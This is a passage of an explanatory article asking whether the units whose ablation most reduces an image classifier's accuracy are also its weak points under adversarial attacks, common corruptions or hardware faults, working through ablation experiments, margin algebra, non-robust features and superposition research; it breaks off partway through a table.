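# Do the units whose removal hurts a classifier most mark its weak points?

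## Units, ablation, class confusion and robustness

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom", "waterfall" or "ski resort". It has hundreds or thousands of feature detectors that respond to patterns in the picture, and it combines their responses to choose the label. Researchers can switch off one detector at a time and measure accuracy again. Accuracy usually changes little, but a few detectors each lower it a good deal when switched off. The question is whether those detectors are also the network's weak points, where an attacker or a dirty lens would do most harm.

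Removing a unit shows what a classifier depends on, which only partly overlaps with where it is easily fooled. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by how much each contributes to accuracy on clean images and how much each contributes to an attack. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The lists clearly differ, but this figure probably understates their overlap. The attack score was the attacker's success rate minus clean accuracy, so a filter that matters for clean accuracy loses points on the attack score by construction.

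Inception-v3 is now outdated, and so are most of the networks in the direct evidence. These are convolutional networks that researchers tested between 2018 and 2021. Newer work also covers vision transformers, a later design that processes an image as a set of patches.

### From channels to class scores

In a convolutional layer, a filter (a small grid of learned weights) slides across the input and computes one number at each position. These numbers form a map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present and low values elsewhere. The filter and its map make up a channel, also called a unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions. One unit responds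 to airplanes, although the training labels named scenes such as "hangar" and "runway", not airplanes.

Single units are at least a reasonable place to start, though not everyone accepts that they are the right thing to study. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", argued that the whole space of activations, rather than any one unit, holds most of the meaning. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by removing random directions in that space, each a mixture of many units, and comparing the damage with that from removing real units. Removing real units did more damage to particular classes.

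Networks differ in how they get from maps to a label. The simplest arrangement is the one that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out. The network averages each map in the last convolutional layer to a single number, $F_k$ for unit $k$. For each class $c$ it multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

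A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It doesn't change their order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

In an invented example, a network with just two units, one for bunk beds and one for lamps, classifies a photograph of a youth hostel. The bunk-bed unit averages 2.0 and the lamp unit 1.0. For "youth hostel", the weights are 1.5 on bunk beds and 1.0 on lamps, so the score is 4.0. For "bedroom", they are 0.5 and 2.0, so the score is 3.0. The network answers "youth hostel", and the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is 1.0. Setting the bunk-bed unit to zero lowers the scores to 1.0 and 2.0, so the margin falls to −1.0 and the answer changes to "bedroom".

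### Boundaries, and how far away they are

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of all images on which their scores tie. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measure an image's distance from it as the size of the smallest change that flips the answer. They and many others call that distance the margin too. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, separates the "output margin", which is a gap between scores, from margins that are distances. It is clearer to use "margin" only for the score gap, because that gap can change while the distance stays the same. For example, doubling every weight in the final sum above doubles every margin but leaves the boundary where it was, since every tie remains a tie.

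The distance to the decision boundary also depends on direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which told the two classes apart. Along that dimension, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5. When they confined the search to the other 99, it was 12.4. On ImageNet photographs, broad, smooth changes reached the boundary at a shorter distance than fine-grained ones. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that natural images mostly lie close to a decision boundary, yet networks are fairly robust to random noise. The effect of direction helps explain how both can be true, since random noise seldom points in a direction where the boundary is close.

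A boundary is fragile under a given kind of input change if a small change of that kind can move many correctly classified images across it. *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some classes are far more vulnerable than others, and that images pushed out of their own class land in some neighbouring classes much more often than in others, even with equal numbers of training images per class.

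### One ablation, step by step

Ablation means replacing a unit's output with an uninformative value and measuring what changes. In their 2018 experiments, Zhou and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene.

1. Run the intact network on images that it did not see in training, 200 for each class, and record its accuracy overall and on each class.
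2. Set the unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it contributes nothing for any image.
3. Leave everything else alone and do not retrain. Retraining would let other units take over the work, and the experiment would then measure whether the network can learn to do without the unit, which is another question.
4. Run the same images again and subtract the new accuracies from the old.
5. Restore the unit and go on to the next.

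Some researchers, including Ghorbani and Zou, replace a unit's output with its average instead of zero. This choice can change the result, because part of the damage may come from the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in one block of a recent vision network, a control disturbance of equal size did at least as much harm as the real ablation.

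The subtraction can be done over all images, which gives the overall drop, or over the images of one class, which gives the class accuracy drop. A network with 365 classes therefore has 365 class accuracy drops for each unit. If every class has the same number of images, the overall drop is the average of these, so it can hide a large drop in one class. For example, removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The youth hostel drop amounts to about 46 of 73,000 images, so it has little effect on overall accuracy.

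Bau and colleagues found the same pattern with small groups of units in VGG-16. They tested each class as a yes-or-no question on a balanced set of images, so guessing would score 50%. Removing four of the 512 units lowered accuracy on "ski resort" from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units lowered "ski resort" accuracy to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

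A high-impact unit is one whose ablation lowers accuracy on clean images much more than ablating a typical unit of the same layer. As the bed unit shows, the definition must also specify which clean images are used to measure accuracy.

### What a confusion matrix adds

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mistakes images for, while a drop in class accuracy shows only how many more images it gets wrong. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100 images per class, before and after the ablation of a bunk-bed unit.

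| True class | Answer "bedroom" | Answer "youth hostel" | Answer "ski resort" | Class accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 80 → 76 | 18 → 21 | 2 → 3 | 4 points |
| Youth hostel | 20 → 44 | 76 → 49 | 4 → 7 | 27 points |
| Ski resort | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 96 → 97 | −1 point |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, a drop of 10 points, which is the average of the drops for each class (4, 27 and −1). Nearly all of the damage comes from 24 more hostels being classified as bedrooms, while the number of bedrooms classified as hostels barely grows. Class confusion is this pattern of which classes the network mistakes for which others. A researcher who sees it may well conclude that the network relies on the bunk-bed unit to separate hostels from bedrooms, and that the boundary between them is fragile.

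The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second does not follow. A confusion matrix counts images that are already on the wrong side of a boundary and contains no information about how close the others are to it. Two classes that are never confused could still lie very close together. Ablation also differs from an attack because it shifts the boundary by changing the network, whereas an attack changes only the image. A large shift in the boundary when a unit is removed therefore does not make the boundary easy to cross while the unit is in place.

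### Robust to what?

Robustness is the ability to keep giving right answers when something goes wrong, and at least three different things can go wrong.

Someone may change the input on purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations, which the network misclassifies with high confidence. In this setting, a weak point is a direction in which a tiny change, often invisible to people, moves an image across a decision boundary. The change may be one that no camera would produce.

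Inputs can also change by accident, through common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$, or $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, where $f(c(x))$ is the network's answer on the corrupted image and $y$ is the true label. Adversarial robustness is instead the accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A weak point for corruptions is therefore a common type of degradation that makes the network misclassify many images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a network's predictions substantially more stable under common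 perturbations, so the two kinds of robustness do not always improve together.

The third case is damage inside the network, not to the input. *AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes weight faults, which are flipped bits in the stored parameters, from activation faults, which are flipped bits in the input or in the signals passing between layers. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that radiation and timing and retention errors in memory can cause such flips. It also shows that flips in the least significant bits hardly affect a vision transformer's accuracy. In this case, a weak point is a component whose failure turns many correct answers into wrong ones.

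Setting all of a unit's weights to zero is a form of internal damage, more orderly than the damage radiation causes, so a high-impact unit is by definition a weak point in this third sense. Evidence is needed to show that it also marks fragility under changed inputs, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images), and then set growing shares of the weights to zero. Adversarial training helped against attacks, but the network trained that way lost accuracy at lower fault rates, the opposite of what one would expect if robustness were a single property. The study used one small network over five runs, and with 40% of the weights at zero the standard deviation of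 its accuracy exceeded 30 points, so the result shows little more than the direction of the effect.

### Three claims in one

"High-impact units are the weak points" bundles together three claims, and evidence for any one of them can leave the others untouched.

Testing whether high-impact units lie behind fragile boundaries requires comparing a unit's ablation drop with the distance between images and the boundary in the intact network. The drop alone is not enough, because a unit that contributes a lot to the score can flip even images far from the boundary. In the hostel example, removing the bunk-bed unit could flip an image with a comfortable margin, whereas removing a minor unit can flip only images that were nearly tied to begin with. How far each margin moves can be calculated with simple algebra.

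**Channels tied to class confusions underlie fragile boundaries.** They need not be the units whose removal hurts the classifier most, because researchers find them by tracing errors back to the channels that seem to produce them. This tracing is unreliable. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents a visual tool for this task, and in its evaluation users picked out channels that appeared to activate wrongly. When the researchers removed all of these channels, the model's performance did not change.

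Bau and colleagues attacked 1,000 images and found that the units whose output changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and to the class the attacker wanted. This suggests that important units may be weak points, but we would expect those units to change anyway, because an attack that turns a ski resort into a bedroom has to lower one class's score and raise the other's. The match looks looser in a vision transformer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) finds few neurons in the early layers that rank as important only on attacked images, but a share of 30–40% in the middle layers.

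Intervening on units gives better evidence than observing them. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) applied adversarial perturbations to one first-layer channel at a time, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Perturbing some channels reduced the network's accuracy by up to 19%, while perturbing others had almost no effect. Determining whether the most harmful channels are also those whose removal hurts most on clean images requires a further comparison. Ghorbani and Zou instead removed the 16 filters that contributed most to their attack. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy fell by seven points. But the modified network remained vulnerable to an adaptive attack, one computed afresh against it with knowledge of which filters were missing, so attacks can succeed without those 16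 filters.

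## What theory predicts about important units and close boundaries

Ablations and attacks both change a classifier's margin, and in the last layer simple algebra shows how closely their effects should agree. Units with large weights should tend to rank high in both. But a unit can matter a great deal for accuracy and be almost useless to an attacker, or the reverse.

### One margin, two ways to change it

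Take an image whose correct class is $i$ and whose closest rival is class $j$. Let $a_k$ be the output of unit $k$ on that image, and let $v_k = w_k^i - w_k^j$ be the difference between the weights that the two classes put on the unit. The margin is then

$$m = \sum_k v_k a_k + b$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two classes' constant terms. A unit with positive $v_k$ counts towards the correct class when it is active, and one with negative $v_k$ counts towards the rival.

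Ablation replaces $a_k$ with some value $r_k$, which changes the margin by

$$-v_k(a_k - r_k)$$

This is exact for the two classes concerned. If the ablation raises a third class's score above the original rival's, the true margin falls further.

An attack changes the image instead. How fast a unit's output responds to each pixel is its gradient, $\nabla a_k$. An image change of size at most $e$ can alter the margin through unit $k$ by at most about

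$$e\,|v_k|\,\lVert\nabla a_k\rVert$$

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses the same step, in which the gradient of the difference between two scores is the difference in their last-layer weights multiplied by the gradient of the features.

Both expressions contain $v_k$, so the two rankings should be somewhat correlated. The correlation should also appear in how much units change under attack, because the most efficient attack follows the combined gradient $\sum_k v_k \nabla a_k$, in which units with large weights count for more. Apart from $v_k$, the effect of ablation depends on how far the unit's output is from the replacement value, while the effect of an attack depends on how easily the output moves, and the algebra doesn't relate these two quantities.

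### Three units and one image

The numbers below are invented, with $b = 0$. The intact margin is $5 + 0.5 - 3 = 2.5$.

| Unit | Weight difference $v$ | Output $a$ | Gradient size | Margin after zeroing the unit | Most that a change of size 1.2 removes through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.40 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.24 |

Zeroing A flips the prediction, while zeroing B has little effect. But B matters more than A to an attacker. If one perturbation of size 1.2 can push all three units in the harmful direction at once, it reduces the margin by 2.76, which is enough to flip the prediction, and 2.4 of that reduction comes through B.

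Adding up the units' separate contributions gives an upper bound on what the attacker can remove, because the three gradients may point in different directions in the space of images and the attacker can apply only one perturbation. If the gradients were at right angles to one another, the best perturbation of size 1.2 would remove about 2.41, and the image would barely keep its label.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose A's average output over many images is 4.8. Replacing A's output with that average (mean ablation) leaves a margin of 2.3, so A looks trivial even though it looked indispensable when its output was set to zero. Both results are correct, but zeroing measures the effect of removing A's signal entirely, while mean ablation measures the effect of what A contributes to this image beyond its average contribution.

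The example also assumes that B's output can fall from 0.5 to −1.9. This can happen in a layer whose outputs can be negative, such as the final feature layer in many vision transformers, but not right after a ReLU, the step in most convolutional networks that turns negative values into zero. After a ReLU, B can lose only 0.5, so the same perturbation removes at most 0.86 and the image keeps its classification by a comfortable margin.

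In such networks, zero ablation gives an upper bound on the damage from one kind of attack. An attacker who suppresses a unit that favours the correct class can remove at most $v_k a_k$ from the margin, the same amount that zeroing the unit removes. This bound does not cover attacks that switch on a unit favouring the rival. If B's weight difference is changed to −1, the margin starts at 1.5. The attack can now raise B by 2.4 and easily flip the classification, even though removing B would have raised the margin on this image to 2.0. B's importance would show up on the rival's own images instead, so it is worth checking accuracy drops for both classes before calling a unit harmless.

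Removing a unit also removes its gradient. In the original example, zeroing B cuts the margin by a fifth, but the other two units can then reduce it by only 0.3 per unit of perturbation. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of about 6.7 to flip the image's classification, up from about 1.1.

### What flipped images reveal

An ablation lowers accuracy by flipping images from right to wrong, and it flips an image only if it lowers the image's margin by more than its original value. For example, four cat photographs, with dog as the closest rival, might have margins of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and four ship photographs, with truck as the closest rival, might have margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Lowering every margin by 1.2 would flip two of the cats and none of the ships, while lowering every margin by 7 would flip all eight images.

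We can infer from the small shift that the two flipped cats had margins below 1.2, and that cats and dogs are closer together than ships and trucks, at least in score. The large shift shows only that every margin was below 7. Small drops can therefore locate close boundaries, while the largest drops, which make a unit "high-impact", reveal the least about them.

"Small" must refer to the shift in the margin, though, and a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee a small shift. A unit can be inactive on most images but decide the classification of a few, like the AlexNet bed unit. Distinguishing such a unit from one that shifts every margin only slightly requires the shift $v_k(a_k - r_k)$ for each image. But anyone with access to the last layer can read the intact network's margins directly, so ablation is a roundabout way to find the narrow ones.

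Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, so an image with a wide margin and a steep gradient can be closer to the boundary than one with a narrow margin and a shallow gradient. A guaranteed answer requires a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much the network can amplify any change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show that if the constant for the class scores is $L$, no change smaller than

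$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. This is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary and may fall far short of it. The cheap way to get $L$ is to multiply the limits of the individual layers, which typically gives far too large a number. Sixteen layers that can each double a change have a product of 65,536, even if no image change ever gets doubled sixteen times in a row. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives a bound of the same form and ties its constant to the size of the gradient.

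Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well margins track distances to the boundary in 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used an attack to search for the nearest boundary point to each of 10,000 test images, then checked whether ranking the images by margin gave the same order as ranking them by distance. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the networks. In the other two it was 0.28 and 0.43, and their robust accuracy did not set them apart from the rest.

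So the margin is usually a decent guide in networks that have had adversarial training, but most networks in the ablation literature have not had it. Ngnawé and colleagues note that distances may mean little in a network with no adversarial robustness, because every image is then close to a boundary. If an ablation makes such a network misclassify cats, we still need separate evidence that cats are easy to attack.

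### Where the algebra gives out

The ablation formula is exact in the last layer, but the attack formula is a first-order approximation. It assumes that each unit keeps responding to changes in the input at the same rate as at the original image. This assumption is reasonable for a tiny perturbation but becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, because units switch on and off.

In earlier layers, there is no fixed $v_k$. A unit's effect on the margin passes through all the later layers, so the weight must be replaced by a slope that differs from image to image. That slope may approximate the effect of an attack fairly well if the attack changes the unit only slightly. Zeroing the unit is a much larger change, often well beyond the range where the slope applies. The two measurements are then no longer guaranteed to share a factor.

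The effect of removing a unit also depends on the other units. Suppose a later unit passes on the larger of two earlier units' outputs, and both outputs equal 4. Removing either earlier unit changes nothing, because the other still supplies a 4, but removing both removes the signal. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore rank both near the bottom in importance. Normalisation also makes units interact, because it rescales a layer's outputs by their overall size, so removing one large output changes the scale of all the others.

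### Useful features that are easy to perturb

The three-unit example shows that importance and fragility can come apart but not how often they do in networks trained on real images. The best-known theory here comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features, the same form as the margin above, and they define two properties for a feature $f$ in a problem with two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label:

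$$\rho = \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,]$$

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero and a $\gamma$ below zero, so it points to the right class on clean images but, on average, to the wrong one under attack.

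Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have a mean of zero, so under these definitions, ablating a feature of positive weight $w$ by replacing it with its mean lowers the average score for the correct class by $w\rho$. An attack aimed at that feature lowers it by $w(\rho - \gamma)$. Take two features of equal weight, one robust with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the other non-robust with $\rho = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.8$. Ablating the robust feature lowers the score five times as much as ablating the non-robust one (0.5 against 0.1), but attacking the non-robust feature lowers it nine times as much as attacking the robust one (0.9 against 0.1). Attacking a non-robust feature always does more harm than ablating it, because its $\gamma$ is negative, which means that under attack it counts against the correct class on average.

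To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. They gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on correctly labelled test photographs, where guessing would score 10% and ordinary training scored 95.3%. A little of this accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbations shifted towards the new label. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which every image of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on robust features would misclassify the test photographs. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7%.

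I find that second number hard to explain unless the perturbations contain real, predictive patterns. It doesn't show that every attack works through such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that an attack need not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacked images "adversarial bugs" if they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and do not directly use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

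*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, informative parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, these features would not necessarily look like noise to someone inspecting units, and a unit with a sensible label could still be easy to perturb.

### Many weak features together

A high-impact unit matters on its own, but a classifier's vulnerability need not come from units that do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical example with one strong feature and many faint ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95. Each of the $d$ faint features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted very slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label.

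With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one faint feature predicts the label correctly about 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise, can move that expected value to three standard deviations on the wrong side and reduce accuracy to about 0.1%.

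Removing any one of the faint features changes accuracy by less than one image in a million. No unit in this classifier has a high impact, but the attacker can still defeat it almost completely. In a classifier that used only the strong feature, by contrast, removing that feature would cut accuracy from 95% to chance, but no perturbation smaller than 1 could flip the feature's sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable in this setting. Any classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The theorem concerns artificial data built to make the point, so it shows that the conflict can occur but not how common it is. They found a similar pattern in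 linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose predictiveness fell below a certain threshold.

In the models that *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyses, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is small whenever the non-robust features contribute little to clean accuracy. The dangerous features are therefore those that are both useful and non-robust. Ablation can help to find useful features, at least when a single unit carries them, but it doesn't show whether they are robust.

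### Features that share units

All of this treats features as if each had its own unit. They may not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that store more features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction spread over several units. This is superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature $j$ has direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and strength $s_j$, a later layer that looks for it picks up

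$$s_j + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

and everything after the first term is interference. Natural images activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. Fifty features that each overlap with the target by 0.1, each raised by just 0.1, add 0.5 to it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per unit but was cautious about extending this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In their toy networks, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. Their evidence for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders,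 which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of features, with few active at once. Clean images activated about 126 features in the last stage, and images from a strong attack activated 351. This is consistent with the attack working by activating many features, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

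*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) connects this account back to $v_k$. It proves that, in a simple linear network, the best attack from one class to another follows the difference between the two classes' weights, mapped back to the input. Attacks found by an ordinary search in such networks had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, so that nothing had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

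Stevinson and colleagues' results for vision transformers are more mixed. They narrowed the layer before the class scores and tested whether overlaps between the class weights predicted which other classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%. When they didn't narrow the layer and used the lightest regularisation they tried, the correlation was 0.14. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, which seems right, and the low correlations suggest that it explains only a modest part of what happens when the final layer has enough dimensions for all the classes.

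Superposition and non-robust features are partly rival explanations of brittleness. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's brittleness to the data pattern it responds to. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two explanations in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using a toy network and 100 artificial features, 30 strong and 70 faint. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, which left fewer to superpose. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones, and the network was trained to reproduce its input, not classify it, so the clean result depends heavily on the design.

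If superposition explains much of a classifier's vulnerability to attack, studying single units is the wrong way to find its weak points. Each unit serves several features, so ablating it disturbs all of them a little, and the weakness lies in overlaps between features, spread over many units. Clean images would also be a poor test, since they rarely activate features in the combinations that an attack uses.

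It is unclear how far this applies to real classifiers, and the best counter-evidence comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Across several architectures, adversarial training did reduce it when the task was hard for the size of the network, cutting the number of features by up to 60% on ten-class problems. On two-class problems, the number of features increased, at most doubling. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. The deep layers are where Bau and colleagues found the units that individual classes depend on, so the prediction fails where ablation is most informative.

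## What ablation experiments find

In the convolutional networks that researchers tested in 2018, removing a unit from a late layer usually did almost no harm overall but a lot of harm to a few classes. If each unit serves many features, as superposition implies, removing one should instead do a little harm to many classes. The 2018 networks are now outdated, and studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer designs and mostly remove groups of units, so their results are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

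### Small overall drops, large class drops

Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18, using versions trained on 365 kinds of scene and on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. In three convolutional layers of the scene-trained AlexNet, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

They also recorded the largest drop in class accuracy that removing each unit caused. In the last convolutional layer, this drop exceeded 10 points for more than half of the units. The largest was 50 points, on the class "waterfall", after they removed a unit that responded to waterfalls. Removing that unit also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

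Picking the largest of several hundred drops in class accuracy exaggerates the damage, because the classifier will always get a few more images wrong in some class by chance. ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class, so five more errors make a 10-point drop. But chance can't explain the whole pattern. The scene test had 200 images per class, so a 10-point drop there means 20 fewer correct images overall. Removing random directions for comparison also did less damage, even though chance could have affected those results just as much.

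Zhou and colleagues then removed several units in a row, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy started at about 50%, averaged over all the scene classes. Removing five units lowered it by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. So accuracy on a class typically depends on a small group of units, not just one.

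### Are class-selective units the important ones?

A unit that responds to only one class looks as if it should matter more than one that responds to everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average output on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They set each unit's output to zero, having found in CIFAR-10 networks that mean ablation did more damage, the reverse of what happened to unit A in the three-unit example.

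In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

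Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be misleading. But they measured damage as an average over all test images. When Zhou and colleagues also measured the drop for the worst-affected class, removing selective units again reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but it reduced accuracy on that class more. The results are compatible, because removing a unit that is active on only a few classes has little effect on the other 360.

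The class that a unit's removal hurts most is also partly predictable. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this class using the units of three copies of AlexNet, then tested it on two other copies. It was right for about 39% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

These results don't show that a classifier needs selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that earlier work on selectivity mostly removed single units from trained networks or used indirect, correlational methods. Ablating a trained network shows only what that network came to rely on, and training can change this substantially. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with random channels of the last convolutional layer switched off (dropout), the maximum class drops in that layer became much smaller, and accuracy fell by two points. The drops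 in the preceding layer became larger, perhaps because part of the concentration had moved there. Two networks of similar accuracy can therefore have very different high-impact units, which is a reason to be cautious about treating such units as features of the classification problem itself.

### Reliance on few units and performance on new images

Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. The faster accuracy falls, the more the network relies on a few directions in its activations.

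Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising images, lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of identical design trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 different settings, also on correct labels, the rank correlation between test accuracy and the area under the ablation curve was 0.914.

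These tests used new but ordinary, unaltered images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show that relying on a few units makes a network fragile in general. A classifier can also be fragile without such reliance. The one that Tsipras and colleagues analysed has 10,000 faint features and hardly relies on any one of them, yet it is still easy to attack. Removing units in random order also averages over all of them, so the resulting curve can't be used to identify a weak one.

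### Units that serve many classes, one class or none

The clearest examples of different kinds of unit come from a very small network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 94.6% accuracy. They then removed the units of the first hidden layer one by one.

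| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | Over 80 points lost on 1, 4, 7 and 9, and about 30 on 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5.7 points gained on 5, despite the overall loss |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Losses mainly among 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Losses almost entirely on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little change |

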